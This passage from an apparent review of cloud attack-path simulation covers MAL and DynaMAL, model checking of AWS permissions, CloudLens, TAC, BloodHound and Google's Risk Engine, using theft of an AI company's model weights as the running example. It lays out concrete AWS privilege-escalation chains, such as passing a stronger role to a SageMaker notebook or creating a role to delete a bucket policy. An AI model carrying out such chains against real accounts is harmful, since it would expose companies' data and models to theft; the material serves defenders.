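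In the example, the times to break into the notebook server, get the engineer's password and enter the internal network can instead be drawn from exponential distributions with averages of 12, 5 and 8 days, while the other steps keep their fixed times. Short times are then the most common, with an occasional very long one. In one draw, the three times might be 3, 9 and 4 days. The notebook's credentials are available on day 4 and the login on day 10, so the attacker uses the credentials and has the weights on day 6. In another draw, the times are 20, 2 and 6 days, so the login works on day 7 and the attacker has the weights on day 9.

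Over many draws, the average time to theft is about 8.9 days, two days less than in the table, because an attacker with two routes benefits from good luck on either. The chance of a theft is about 44% within a week and about 87% within two weeks. The notebook route is faster in 49% of the draws, although a defender who looked only at average times would have dismissed it as four days slower.

The calculation takes little computing power. Novokhrestov and colleagues report that a small 2016 Apple laptop took less than three minutes to process 1,000 sample graphs of half a million steps each.

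The AND rule takes the later of two times, which assumes that the attacker works on the password and the network simultaneously, as a team could. A lone intruder who does one job after the other needs 5 + 8 + 1 = 14 days to log in, a day longer than the notebook route would take. The rule can therefore underestimate how long an attack takes and, for some attackers, give the wrong fastest path.

### Where the times come from

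Modellers must supply a probability distribution for every attack step. In *A Method for Assigning Probability Distributions in Attack Simulation Languages*, Xiong, Hacks and Lagerström (2021) acknowledge that research on the subject is scarce and that modellers often rely on the judgement of security experts. They propose a more systematic method and test the resulting language by simulating a known attack. Novokhrestov and colleagues list possible sources for the distributions, including vulnerability databases, earlier studies, system logs and hackers' knowledge of their own work. None of these directly records how long each step takes in a given company's cloud.

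The time estimates can be coarse. In a teaching example by Hacks and colleagues, phishing takes an average of 10 time units and password guessing takes 50. On Johnson's slides, the Amazon language assigns a single exponential distribution to all high-complexity vulnerabilities. These may include both a flaw with a ready-made exploit on the internet and one that only a handful of specialists could use.

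How much a bad time estimate matters depends on the question. It can't create or remove an attack path, because the paths come from the assets and their links. An expert who is wrong by the same factor at every step doesn't change the ranking of paths either, since doubling the time for each step doubles the total for each path. Errors that differ between steps can change the ranking.

Suppose the company in the example can make only one repair. Closing the engineer's route raises the average time to reach the weights from 8.9 to 15 days, while repairing the notebook server raises it to only 12.9, so the engineer's route should come first. If the expert had estimated an average of 6 days for breaking into the notebook server instead of 12, the average time to the weights would be only 9 days after closing the engineer's route but still 12.9 after repairing the server, so the server should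 come first. Few experts could say confidently whether an unknown attacker needs 6 days or 12.

A careful user would rerun the simulation with several plausible values and trust only the recommendations that stay the same. The totals in days deserve even less trust, because Holm and colleagues found that severity scores alone, an obvious starting point for such estimates, predicted attack times poorly.

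### The Amazon model and its tests

KTH built its cloud language with the payments company Klarna and Foreseeti, a spin-off that Google later bought. In *Proactive risk and threat simulations in the cloud*, KTH describes the aim as creating a digital copy of an organisation's cloud and simulating attacks on it. The program fills in the copy from AWS configuration data and a vulnerability scan, builds the attack graph and calculates the shortest paths to valuable assets. The user needs little security expertise because the attack knowledge is already in the language.

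Engström, Johnson and colleagues (2023) report the results in *Automated Security Assessments of Amazon Web Service Environments*, published in ACM Transactions on Privacy and Security. In their main test, they ran the language on four AWS environments built by third parties, using securiCAD Vanguard, a commercial tool based on the language. They also measured its performance on models supplied by anonymous users and compared it with a similar open-source tool. They write that, by March 2020, the language could represent the essential structures of AWS along with cloud tactics and threats.

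The tests also showed that some attacker tactics were missing, as were steps in which the attacker collects data, such as finding credentials left exposed. The second gap is hard to fix using configuration records alone. AWS can list a company's buckets and who may read them, but that list won't reveal a password pasted into a script. This gap could be serious for an AI company, because engineers may paste keys into notebooks to get an experiment running.

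The project also included tests on CloudGoat, a tool from the security firm Rhino Security Labs that sets up deliberately vulnerable AWS environments for practice. One of its exercises recreates the Capital One breach, as the firm explains in *The Capital One Breach & "cloud_breach_s3" CloudGoat Scenario*. Loading that environment and checking whether the program returns the path from the firewall to the buckets would be a natural test for a simulation. In summarizing their results, Engström, Johnson and colleagues write that the issues the language covers resemble common ones "with real-world precedents", which is a weaker claim than having reproduced a breach.

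Even a successful reproduction of the breach would prove less than it seems to, because whoever builds it already knows to include the firewall's flaw. In ordinary use, a scanner would have to report that flaw, as with the notebook's login page. A customer can avoid depending on the scanner by starting some simulations with the firewall already under an attacker's control, which would immediately reveal the broad role.

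*Cyber Attack Simulations for Cloud Environments* (Engström, 2021) describes an ongoing project in which a human judge would evaluate anonymised attack paths, some from the simulation and some from human experts. The evaluation is based on the Feigenbaum test, a variant of the Turing test in which a machine has to match a specialist's reasoning. This comparison can show whether simulated paths make sense to an expert, but not whether attackers would succeed on them, which the Swedish test of MulVAL measured directly. A judge who sees only finished paths also couldn't notice any that the simulation missed.

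### Attackers who create and delete

In an ordinary MAL simulation, the attacker can move through the attack graph but cannot change the system that the graph describes. This problem came up during work on the Amazon model, and more data would not solve it. The program derives the graph from the system model once, before the attack begins, which *Modeling and Simulating with Adversary-driven System Architecture Dynamics* (Engström, Nebbione and Ekstedt, 2025) compares to a one-way street.

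Cloud attackers often change the system they are attacking. Suppose an intruder steals the credentials of a junior developer who can't read the model weights but can create functions, which are small programs that the cloud runs on request, and attach any existing role to them. The intruder creates a function, attaches an administrator's role to it and has it copy the weights. That function did not exist when the program took its inventory, so a graph made from the inventory has no step for running it.

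A modeller can patch simple cases by adding a direct step from "may create functions and attach this role" to "has the rights of this role". This works when only the final privilege matters, but it becomes awkward when the new object gives the attacker several new options, or when the attacker has to build two things and connect them. It doesn't help with deletion. An intruder who deletes a server also destroys every path through it, perhaps including one the intruder still needed. This breaks MulVAL's assumption that attackers never lose a privilege.

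Everything that could be created can't be listed in advance either. Someone who can create one function can create more, and each could have a different role, so the complete graph has no natural limit.

### DynaMAL: a graph that grows during the attack

KTH researchers published their solution in 2024 as *A Metalanguage for Dynamic Attack Graphs and Lazy Generation*, and Engström developed it further in the 2026 dissertation. The Dynamic Meta Attack Language, or DynaMAL, keeps MAL's asset types and attack steps but allows a step to carry a rule for changing the system model. The slides by Engström and colleagues give this example:

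```
asset CreateFunction extends APIAction {
  | execute >
    A> Namespaces / resources[Function]
}
```

The `A` means that the program adds an object when the simulated attacker executes the action. The rest of the line specifies that the object is a function and that it goes among the resources of the namespaces linked to this action. A matching rule with `R` removes a function. The location is always relative to the action, so an attacker with rights over one part of the cloud can't create objects in another. To apply these rules, the program only has to select parts of the graph and add or remove nodes and links.

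"Lazy generation" means that the program builds each part of the graph only when the attack gets there. For the stolen developer account, the simulation would go roughly as follows:

1. The program generates the steps open to the account, including the creation of a function.
2. The attacker takes that step, and the program adds a new function to the system model.
3. The program looks up the attack steps that belong to functions and attaches them to the graph. The attacker can now give the function a role and run it.
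4. Running the function opens the steps that the administrator's role permits, among them reading the weights.

Changes to the graph now update the system model, as well as the reverse, and the rest of the graph, which would be endless, never has to be generated. KTH's *Attack Simulations for Cyberdefense* also sketches rules by which a defender, too, can change the model, replacing an insecure arrangement of components with a secure one.

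This flexibility makes the calculation harder. In a fixed graph, the program can calculate the earliest time for every step in one pass. Once actions can alter the system, the order of the steps matters again, and the number of possible situations multiplies as it did in Sheyner and Wing's state-by-state graphs. Engström and colleagues therefore search by trial and error, using two standard methods. In ant colony optimisation, many simulated "ants" wander through the graph and leave markers, like the scent trails of real ants, that are stronger on shorter routes. Later ants tend to follow the stronger markers, so they gradually settle on a short path. Simulated annealing then refines the result by trying changes to it. It sometimes accepts a change for the worse, to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre solution, but does so less often as it proceeds.

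They tried this on three CloudGoat exercises of increasing difficulty. The easy one centres on Lambda, Amazon's service for running functions, and the medium one on CodeBuild, its service for compiling and testing software. The hard one is called "Attachment". The search solved all three automatically. Engström calls the combined results "near-optimal" in the abstract but gives no figure there, so the abstract doesn't show whether the search typically came within one step of the best solution or within five.

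The exact distance matters little to a defender, because a path that is slightly longer than necessary still shows which permissions need tightening. How often the search misses an existing path matters more, but three exercises are too few to estimate that. An exhaustive search of a fixed graph can establish that the model contains no path. An ant-colony search that finds no path may have stopped too early, so its empty result is weaker evidence of safety than one from MulVAL or the older Amazon model.

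DynaMAL is still a research tool. Engström's profile page at KTH lists a compiler, a program for building models and a simulation platform that will accompany the language "when finished". Someone would also have to write a DynaMAL language that covers a company's cloud services in enough detail, with a rule for each action that creates or deletes something.

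## Finding permission chains in Amazon accounts: model checking and BloodHound

In the previous section, an intruder with a junior developer's stolen credentials reached the model weights without exploiting a software flaw. Amazon's access rules permitted every request, so a vulnerability scanner would have found nothing to patch. The scanner was the weak point in the Swedish test of MulVAL, but a program can search for these paths without one because AWS keeps exact records of who holds which permission. The hard part is working out what people can do when they use some permissions to gain others.

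Shevrin and Margalit (2023), in *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*, describe an account in which two careful rules leave a gap. The role `dept2/Admin` may create and change any role whose name begins with `dept2/`, except itself. A bucket called `classified` has its own policy, which lets roles beginning with `dept1/` read the files and denies everyone else. An intruder who has the credentials of `dept2/Admin` can still read them in five steps:

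1. Create a new role whose name begins with `dept2/`.
2. Give the new role full rights over storage.
3. Assume the new role.
4. Delete the bucket's policy.
5. Read the files.

The role can't expand its own permissions, but it can create another role with more permissions. Neither policy grants full access, so a tool that looks for dangerous wording might not flag either one.

### Turning permissions into a formula

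Shevrin and Margalit find permission chains by model checking, the technique that Sheyner and Wing applied to networks. They describe the account at a given moment with yes-or-no variables. Some record the state of roles, policies and buckets, while others record whose credentials the attacker holds and which request the attacker is making.

Several simplifications reduce the number of variables. The model records only whether a policy is unchanged, updated or deleted. It ignores the content of an update, because an attacker who can rewrite a policy will presumably allow everything. Spare variables represent a fixed number of roles and other objects that the attacker might create, which is a simpler way to handle systems that change during an attack than DynaMAL's. For each name, the program stores only which patterns in the policies it matches, since two new roles that match the same patterns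 are equally useful to an attacker. A version that worked directly with the text of names reached the 20-minute limit on every five-step test, while the version that stored only pattern matches took less than 40 seconds.

One formula, based on AWS's published flowchart, determines whether AWS would allow a request. Other formulas specify what each action changes. The user states a target, such as reading an object in `classified`. The program writes out the formulas for a one-step attack and passes them to a solver, which looks for values that make all of them true and meet the target. If there are none, the program tries two steps, then three. When the solver finds such values, they show the steps of the attack.

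Shevrin and Margalit reject MulVAL's assumption that attackers never lose a privilege. An AWS policy can deny actions as well as allow them, so an attacker who attaches it to a role may give up one privilege to gain another.

### A notebook with a stronger role

Suppose an AI company lets its data scientists start notebooks in SageMaker, Amazon's service for building and running models. Only the role `training` can read the bucket that holds the training data. The scientists' own role can create and open notebooks. It also has the permission `iam:PassRole` for every role, so it can pass, or attach, any role to a notebook, which then acts with that role's rights.

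AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon SageMaker* lists `iam:PassRole` as required to create many of the service's resources. The security company Elastic has written a rule to detect misuse of this permission, *AWS SageMaker Execution Role Passed by Unusual Principal*, and calls the combination of permission to create SageMaker resources and a broad `iam:PassRole` a known escalation path. Google's Vertex AI has comparable paths through its default service identities.

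An intruder has stolen a scientist's credentials. Three variables describe the intruder's progress, and all are false at the start:

- N: a notebook with the `training` role exists.
- T: the intruder can use the `training` role's credentials.
- D: the intruder has read the training data.

At each step the intruder chooses one action: `create`, `open` or `read`. With a prime for a variable's value after the step, the effects are:

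```
N' = N or (create and mayCreate and mayPass)
T' = T or (open and mayOpen and N)
D' = D or (read and mayRead and T)
```

The four `may` terms are AWS's answers to the requests, and here all of them are true. The target is D. One step can't reach it, because reading requires T, which is false at the start. Two steps can't either, because opening the notebook requires N. With three steps, the solver finds a solution:

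| Step | Action | N | T | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | false | false | false |
| 1 | Create a notebook with the `training` role | true | false | false |
| 2 | Open it and take the role's credentials | true | true | false |
| 3 | Read the bucket | true | true | true |

The company can close this path by letting scientists pass only a weaker role. This makes `mayPass` false for `training`, so N, T and D stay false however many steps the intruder takes. The scientists can still start notebooks.

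In the full model, the `may` terms depend on policies that the attacker might be able to change. If the scientists' role could rewrite its own policy, the solver would find a two-step attack before it got to the notebook. The attacker would grant the role permission to read the bucket, then read it.

### What the model checker found at a bank

Shevrin and Margalit measured speed on data from a large financial institution, into which they inserted weaknesses. For single accounts with 200 to 700 resources and attacks of one to five steps, a laptop needed between 4 and 38 seconds. Searching several accounts for a two-step attack, without specifying whose credentials the attacker had stolen, took longer:

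| Accounts | Seconds |
|---|---|
| 5 | 26 |
| 10 | 63 |
| 20 | 84 |
| 40 | 149 |
| 80 | 389 |

According to the paper's abstract, results take under a minute for "tens of AWS accounts with hundreds of resources". These timings support that claim for a handful of accounts. Six and a half minutes for 80 accounts would still be fast enough for a nightly check, although longer attacks across many accounts would presumably take more time.

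The institution's security team also used the program on about 100 accounts that were not yet in production. The team submitted 141 requests, such as who could read a certain bucket, and 99 of them returned at least one path. About 60% of the paths had a single step, and some of those belonged to people who were supposed to have access. Shevrin and Margalit estimate that about half of the findings needed fixing. Changing one policy usually removed most of the paths to a target.

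In one case, someone had apparently copied a policy from another account without changing the account numbers. A statement meant to restrict a role therefore named a role in the other account and had no effect.

Shevrin and Margalit ran each detected attack as a script in a test environment to confirm that AWS behaved as the model predicted. This is good evidence that the reported paths work, but it can't reveal paths the program missed. They write that the targets of the 42 requests that returned no results really were unreachable, but the search stopped at ten steps, and they had removed the part of the algorithm that could rule out longer attacks.

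The program can miss an attack because it checks only the actions that someone has listed for it. The list covers functions, virtual machines and several other services but not SageMaker, so the program would not find the notebook path until someone added the necessary actions. Other tools have similar gaps. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing pathfinding.cloud* presents a library of 65 ways to escalate privileges in AWS, including 27 that none of the open-source tools the team evaluated detected. These 27 can actually be carried out, because Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing pathfinding labs* describes a practice environment for each one and a script that performs the attack.

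### CloudLens: attacks as plans

A planner is a program that takes a starting situation, a goal and a set of weighted actions, and looks for the sequence with the lowest total weight that reaches the goal. *CloudLens* (Kazdagli, Tiwari and Kumar, 2024) uses a planner to find attacks. It turns an AWS configuration into short records, such as "the scientist may assume the training role". To represent permissions to change permissions, it uses a longer kind of record, which means that an identity may add a new record. Every action has the same weight, so the planner favors short attacks over ones with unnecessary harmless steps, such as reading a public file.

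The planner has six possible goals, including deleting resources, copying sensitive data to a public bucket and encrypting data for ransom. This range is useful to a company that guards training data, because an intruder can destroy or steal the data without becoming an administrator.

Kazdagli and colleagues tested the method on the AWS configurations of 14 commercial organisations. They found 507 users without administrator rights whose stolen credentials would allow at least one of the attacks. In nearly every organisation, at least one user could encrypt data for ransom, which requires little more than permission to write files and create an encryption key. Most plans had two or three actions, one of which only selects the user whose credentials the attacker has stolen. In one longer plan, a user assumes a role, uses it to assume another, and then attaches an administrator's policy.

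Not all 507 users represent mistakes. At one organisation, many users could copy sensitive-looking files to a public bucket, but the files contained synthetic data for software development. The planner can't distinguish intended from unintended access.

Shevrin and Margalit's program returns the steps of an attack and finds the shortest attack first. Kazdagli and colleagues prefer planning partly because formal methods typically answer only yes or no, but that objection doesn't apply to this program. Planning does make it easier to penalize some actions more than others, such as those likely to trigger an alarm, but CloudLens doesn't do this.

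The planner also ran out of memory on large configurations. The researchers divided the data by account, and sometimes divided an account into groups of users, so their search could not follow a path from one account into another. To keep the problem small, they left out SageMaker and several other services. They detected 19 of the 31 cases in IAM Vulnerable, a public set of deliberately unsafe configurations, and missed the other 12 because of these omissions.

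### TAC: searching a partly hidden configuration

A company may not show an outside auditor its whole configuration, because the configuration can reveal how the company works and what it is building. *TAC* (Hu and Khurshid, 2023; revised 2026) describes one detector for customers who disclose everything and another for those who don't.

Both detectors trace permission flows. If a user assumes a role, the role's permissions flow to the user. Each possible flow is on or off, and some permissions let their holder turn a flow on. The researchers reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations and grouped those that can turn on a flow into 219 templates. Given a full configuration, TAC found the escalation in all 533 test cases, including the 31 in IAM Vulnerable.

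A customer who wants to keep details private chooses which identities and resources to disclose, and TAC replaces their names with anonymous labels. TAC then presents questions one at a time, each about whether a particular entity holds a particular permission. The customer may decline to answer. After each "yes", TAC infers what else must be true.

In the notebook example, TAC's first question might be whether the scientist may pass the `training` role. If so, the next should be whether that role can read the bucket. If not, asking about the bucket would be wasted, and TAC should try another route. A neural network trained on 2,000 practice cases selects the questions, with the aim of completing a path in as few as possible.

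On 500 other synthetic cases, TAC missed 57% of the escalations with a limit of 10 questions and 27% with a limit of 100. It also found the escalations in two real company configurations within 60 questions.

A language model generated the synthetic cases, and each contains an escalation. Testing on them can therefore show how often TAC misses an escalation, but not how often it raises a false alarm about a secure account. Hu and Khurshid consider false alarms impossible because every reported path is a sequence of documented actions whose requirements are met. That guarantee depends on how accurately TAC models AWS's rules. TAC assumes that permissions only accumulate, an assumption that Shevrin and Margalit rejected.

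Hu and Khurshid in turn criticise Shevrin and Margalit for describing actions one by one and for missing a category of escalation in which the attacker has another entity change permissions. The first criticism is fair as a point about coverage, but the second looks harsh, because Shevrin and Margalit do model the operation that Hu and Khurshid give as an example. That operation updates a CloudFormation stack, a group of resources that AWS manages together, although Shevrin and Margalit treat it as a way to obtain the stack's role.

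### BloodHound's map of Amazon accounts

BloodHound is a widely used program for mapping attack paths through Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing the users and computers on a company network. SpecterOps, the security company that develops it, extended the commercial version to AWS in July 2026 (*Attack Path Management Comes to AWS*). In August it released a free tool that collects AWS data for BloodHound. SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026) describes the tool in detail.

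The nodes of the graph are identities, such as users and roles, and resources, such as functions, machines, buckets and whole accounts. Most edges represent something that a person who controls one node can do to another. According to BloodHound's older documentation, an edge always points in the direction of the attack. If a developer can replace a function's code, an edge leads from the developer to the function. Another edge leads from the function to the role it runs as, so the developer can act as that role.

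AWSHound has 156 kinds of edge, but the path search follows only 36. The others record useful facts that don't move an attacker forward. For example, a role's policy may list a user as trusted, but the user also needs permission to assume the role. AWSHound records the trust as one edge, and adds a second edge that the search can follow only if both conditions hold. It treats encryption keys as destinations, because decrypting a file gives the attacker data but no new identity.

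Some steps require several permissions at once. For example, an attacker can take over an account by creating a role, attaching an administrator policy to it and then assuming the role, but needs permission for all three actions. MulVAL would represent this with an AND node. AWSHound checks the combination in advance and draws a single edge from the identity to the account, so BloodHound only has to find a chain of edges.

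This makes the search fast. AWSHound processed an organisation with more than 500 accounts in about 15 minutes and produced about 160,000 nodes and 10.5 million edges. But AWSHound's developers must think of each combination beforehand, while Shevrin and Margalit's solver can combine any of the actions it has been given.

A list of permissions shows what each identity may do directly, and AWS's policy simulator checks one action by one identity in one account at a time. The graph lets a defender find which buckets an intruder could reach from a certain machine, or which identities could reach the model weights through any number of roles and accounts. In a demonstration, SpecterOps followed a path from a user in a development account through staging and production to the account that manages the whole organisation. Its researchers created the path for the demonstration, but had encountered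 every step in practice.

Paths can also begin outside Amazon. SpecterOps' *Repository can assume this cloud identity via OIDC federation* describes an edge from a GitHub code repository to an AWS role. Someone who can run automated jobs in the repository may be able to obtain the role's credentials. SpecterOps' *Defend AWS Environments with BloodHound Enterprise* (2026) cites the 2025 breach of Salesloft, a sales software company. The intruder moved from its GitHub environment to its AWS environment and took tokens that gave access to the data of more than 700 organisations.

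SpecterOps says its commercial product keeps false positives near zero, but gives no measurements. AWSHound also has gaps that matter to an AI company. It has no collector for SageMaker, so its graph leaves out the notebooks that the scientist's path goes through. SpecterOps plans to add Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models. The collector for buckets is off by default because it is slow, so a company has to turn it on to see paths to its weights.

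### When a permission is not enough

A list of permissions can also make an identity look more powerful than it is. SpecterOps gives the example of a software deployment role whose policy allows it to create functions and pass any role to them, which looks like a way to run code as an administrator. But the role also has a permissions boundary, a policy that limits what its other policies can grant. The boundary doesn't include permission to pass roles, so AWS refuses the request. A person reading the policies could easily miss this because none of them contains an explicit denial. AWSHound compares the policies and draws no edge.

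Service control policies impose similar limits on whole accounts or groups of accounts. They must allow an action at every level, from the top of the organisation down to the account. These policies are normally visible only from the organisation's management account. If AWSHound can't collect them, it draws the graph without these limits and may show paths that AWS would block.

A resource, such as a storage bucket, may have a policy too. Within one account, AWS lets an identity read a bucket if either its own policy or the bucket's policy allows it, provided nothing denies it. If the identity belongs to another account, both policies must allow it. An auditor who checks only the identity's permissions can therefore miss access that the bucket's policy grants, or report access that the identity doesn't have.

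Conditions cause more uncertainty, because a program that works from stored policies can't know whether a future request will meet them. A policy may, for example, allow a request only from certain internet addresses, or only after the user has confirmed the login on a second device. When they can't check a condition, both AWSHound and Shevrin and Margalit's program keep any permission and ignore any denial that depends on it, so some of the resulting paths won't work in practice. AWSHound stores the conditions with the edge, so an analyst can see what an intruder would have to get around. But if it can't read an encryption key's policy, it assumes that nobody has access to the key, which could hide a real path.

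A role's credentials expire, usually within hours. Shevrin and Margalit assume that they last for the whole attack, which is reasonable because a script can finish the attack in seconds. Expiry would offer little protection in the notebook example, since an intruder who controls the notebook can keep requesting new credentials.

A temporary session can also have its own policy that narrows the role's rights. Shevrin and Margalit leave these policies out of their model because an attacker who assumes a role has no reason to add restrictions. But an intruder who steals someone else's session is bound by any existing restrictions and may be able to do less than the model predicts.

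Permissions that come and go can have the opposite effect and hide a path. Parisel (2026), in *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, studied software identities in a large organisation's Microsoft Azure cloud. One example in the paper is an identity that can only read today but has repeatedly held an owner's rights. An audit based on a single snapshot would rate it as low-risk. In the Azure data, Parisel found escalation patterns that recurred across 18 observation periods. If a training job receives broad rights for an hour each night, a search of the daytime configuration will not find the path those rights create.

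## Google's Risk Engine: how a virtual attacker produces exposure scores

Google Cloud's Risk Engine combines permissions, network connections and software flaws in one simulation, because an intruder can't use a chain of permissions without a way into the cloud. It then scores the results to help defenders who find hundreds of paths decide which to close first. Risk Engine is part of Security Command Center, Google's security product for cloud customers, and grew out of the KTH research on attack simulation.

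KTH researchers founded Foreseeti, which worked with the university on the Amazon model, and Google bought the firm in 2022, according to KTH's *Foreseeti*. Makhija and Lagerström write in *Why (and how) Google Cloud is adding attack path simulation* that the founders took inspiration from industries that already relied on large simulations, such as car crash tests and the structural analysis of bridges. Lagerström, who had helped invent the Meta Attack Language, was by then an engineer at Google.

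Google announced the simulations in June 2023, after dozens of customers had tried an early version. *A better way to stay ahead of attacks* (Nydrén, 2023) describes a customer that was not regularly replacing the keys to one of its service accounts. The account looked harmless because it was named "test". The attack paths showed that it could reach storage buckets outside the test environment, so anyone who stole its credentials could easily have reached production data. The customer's security manager removed the account's administrator rights. By 2024, Google was promoting the simulations as "virtual red teaming".

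### One run

Risk Engine starts each run automatically. From the description by Google Cloud, a run goes roughly as follows:

1. Risk Engine reads the customer's configuration and builds a graph of resources, network connections, permissions and known weaknesses. It needs only read access and installs nothing on the customer's machines.
2. It places a virtual attacker on the public internet, with no legitimate access to the customer's cloud.
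3. The attacker looks for a way in. It tries machines, databases, buckets and functions that the internet can reach. It also tries to obtain credentials, such as service account keys or the accounts of users who log in without a second factor.
4. From each foothold, the attacker tries known methods of moving further, including legitimate permissions, unsafe settings and software flaws.
5. Risk Engine records how often the attacker reaches each high-value asset. It then calculates the scores and draws the paths.

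Nydrén and Jagpal (2024) call the graph a "digital twin" in *How virtual red team technology can find high-risk security issues*. The graph includes the location of sensitive data but no copy of the data or the customer's applications, so simulating the theft of model weights doesn't move the actual weights.

Google describes the virtual attacker as skilled and persistent. It knows the published techniques and never gives up on a method because it is difficult. Real intruders often do, so the assumption is conservative, like MulVAL's assumption that attackers never lose a privilege.

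To find the path from the notebook server to the weights, Risk Engine needs a scanner to report the flaw in the login page, as MulVAL would. But its simulated attacker can also start with stolen credentials. If the service account has a downloadable key, or if an engineer who can use the account logs in with only a password, the simulation may reveal the account's excessive rights even if the scanner missed the flaw.

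The customer sees each path as a diagram from the internet to a high-value asset. Where several lines meet, they are joined by either AND or OR. Risk Engine also looks for toxic combinations during the run and issues a separate finding for each, as *How Risk Engine detects toxic combinations* explains. According to Google Cloud's *Risk reports overview*, a downloadable report lists the attack steps that paths share, the percentage of paths that include each step, and the matching techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. A company could use that list to pick techniques for attack emulation.

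A simulation can easily produce too many attack paths to be useful, as MulVAL did when it produced half a million. Makhija and Lagerström anticipated this and configured the engine to pick out the most valuable assets that an attacker could compromise with the least resistance. Google reports a score rather than the time to compromise, which KTH's programs use to measure resistance.

### Google's case against rules

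Many competing products use prewritten rules to look for dangerous paths. One rule might flag any machine that has a public address, a known vulnerability and access to customer data. Nydrén and Jagpal raise three objections. Even a moderately complex cloud needs a great many rules, and someone has to keep adding more. The rules find only the combinations their writers thought of. And because clouds change quickly, the results soon go out of date unless the rules run often.

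One of Google's customers, a retailer, had an attack path that a rule-writer could easily have overlooked, because a rule that checked only running machines would have missed it. The attacker could connect to a public machine and exploit a flaw there to gain privileges, including the right to restart a second machine that the retailer had suspended. The attacker could then log in to the second machine, which ran a critical business application.

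At a healthcare company, the attacker could phish a user, gain access to a service account and use it to create new keys for other service accounts. Those accounts gave access to several high-value assets. A rule about overprivileged users might not have caught this, because the user's account was only the start of the attack path.

Simulation has an advantage over writing a rule for each attack path, partly because there are so many possible paths. Suppose experts know ten kinds of attack step, which can occur in any order, with repeats. Covering every four-step path would take 10,000 rules, while a simulator needs only descriptions of the ten steps, which it can combine as it runs. In practice many of the sequences are impossible, but the number of possible paths still grows much faster than anyone can write rules.

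BloodHound also joins single steps into paths without a rule for each path, so this argument doesn't favour simulation over every kind of graph search. Makhija and Lagerström separately object that products that build and query a graph make customers manage large sets of queries, and that the results often fail to set the right priorities. A product with good built-in queries and a sensible ranking would address much of that objection.

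Google also claims more in its marketing than the method can deliver. A Google employee posting as pandamoose (2025), in *Why static rules fail and virtual red teaming prevails*, compares rules to a police force that responds only to people on a list of known criminals, and claims that simulation uncovers "unknown unknowns". But the virtual attacker uses known methods that experts have to describe to the program, just as they did in KTH's languages. It can therefore discover unfamiliar combinations of familiar steps, but every path that needs a new kind of step will be missing from the results. Google Cloud is more modest in its documentation, where it says the simulation covers "known unknowns" such as phishing and leaked credentials.

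Simulation results also go out of date, because simulations work from a record of the environment that has to be refreshed.

Google has since added "predefined security graph rules" that work alongside the simulation. An early version appeared in May 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Security Command Center release notes*. One rule listed in Google Cloud's *Predefined detection rules* flags a managed notebook machine that has a high-risk vulnerability and an overprivileged service account, nearly the same combination as on the path to the weights. Another flags a public bucket from which a customer has deployed an AI agent, because outsiders could read the agent's code or tamper with it.

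Rules have advantages that Google's earlier posts didn't mention. When researchers publish a serious flaw, a vendor can write a rule specifically for it. Google has one for a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit that lets an intruder gain extra privileges on machines that run GPU workloads. A rule can also apply without a complete path from the internet. For example, Google's rule for a machine with a high-risk flaw and direct access to a high-value asset applies even if the simulation finds no way for an outsider to reach the machine.

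When Google Cloud announced its plan to buy Wiz, it praised Wiz's product for building a graph of code, cloud resources and the connections between them, and for using that graph to identify attack paths. Google now sells simulation, rules and graph analysis together, which suggests that these methods compete less than its 2024 and 2025 posts implied.

### How the scores work

Risk Engine gives an attack exposure score to each high-value asset and to each finding that exposes one. The customer assigns the assets a priority of high (10), medium (5) or low (1). Google Cloud gives the calculation in outline:

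- Asset score = success rate × priority
- Finding score = success rate × priority × number of high-value assets that the finding exposes

The success rate is the share of simulations in which the attacker reaches and compromises the asset. An asset's score can't exceed 10, but a finding's score has no upper limit.

Suppose a company has two trained models, both with high priority. In 30% of the simulations, the virtual attacker exploits the flaw in the notebook's login page and then compromises both models. Each model scores 0.3 × 10 = 3, and the flaw scores 0.3 × 10 × 2 = 6.

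Now suppose the attacker can also phish an engineer and use the same service account, and that this works in 20% of the simulations, independently of the flaw. At least one of the two routes succeeds in 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 44% of the simulations, so each model's score rises to 4.4. If Risk Engine reports the service account as a chokepoint, that finding scores 0.44 × 10 × 2 = 8.8 because the account is on both routes. The login flaw is on only one, so its score stays at 6, and the service account correctly ranks first.

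This second calculation assumes that a finding's success rate counts only attacks that pass through it. Google doesn't specify this in its outline, but does say that a finding scores higher the more often it occurs on attack paths. The full calculation also depends on the number of possible paths, the difficulty of exploiting a flaw and reports that real attackers have used it. A customer can therefore follow the logic of a score but can't recalculate it.

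The 30% depends on how Google represents a persistent attacker and on the odds it assigns to events such as phishing, so it shouldn't be read as the company's chance of losing a model. When Google Cloud introduced a new scoring algorithm in July 2025, it warned customers that their scores might change slightly. A company that plots its scores over several years could therefore see a change even if its cloud had stayed the same.

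Google's outline also omits the number of simulations, which affects whether rare attack paths are found. If each simulation is an independent random trial, as in KTH's Monte Carlo method, a path that works 1% of the time has a 37% chance of being missed in 100 trials but almost no chance of being missed in 1,000. Google's marketing mentions "millions of attack permutations", but a permutation could be a single attempted step rather than a full simulation.

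Google's evidence for the scores is mainly customer stories. Nydrén, and a year later Nydrén and Jagpal, describe paths that security teams found useful, such as the one in the story of the "test" account. Neither post compares high-scoring assets with the assets that real attackers reached, the kind of comparison Sommestad and Sandström made for MulVAL's predictions.

### When a model has the wrong label

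The scores depend heavily on what the customer has marked as valuable. In the simple example with one route, the company might mislabel model B or leave it out of the set of high-value assets. The attack itself remains the same, with a success rate of 30%:

| Labels | Score of model A | Score of model B | Score of the login flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high priority | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| A high, B low | 3 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
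| A high, B left out | 3 | None | 3 |
| Both low | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Both left out | None | None | 0 |

The figure of 3.3 is based on the assumption that Risk Engine adds up the exposed assets when their priorities differ, which the outline doesn't specify. The last row is the most worrying because the login flaw, if it exposes nothing else on the list, gets the same score as a flaw that leads nowhere.

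A flaw can also score high by exposing many low-priority resources. For example, one that exposes 50 low-priority buckets, each in 30% of the simulations, would score 0.3 × 1 × 50 = 15 and rank above the flaw that exposes both models at high priority. That order might be right if the buckets hold customer records, but not if they hold old log files.

Marking too many assets also distorts the ranking. If the company also gave the notebook server high priority, the login flaw would expose three assets and score 9, even though the models would be in no greater danger. Google Cloud therefore advises customers not to mark machines that matter only as a route to valuable assets. The simulation already takes those machines into account.

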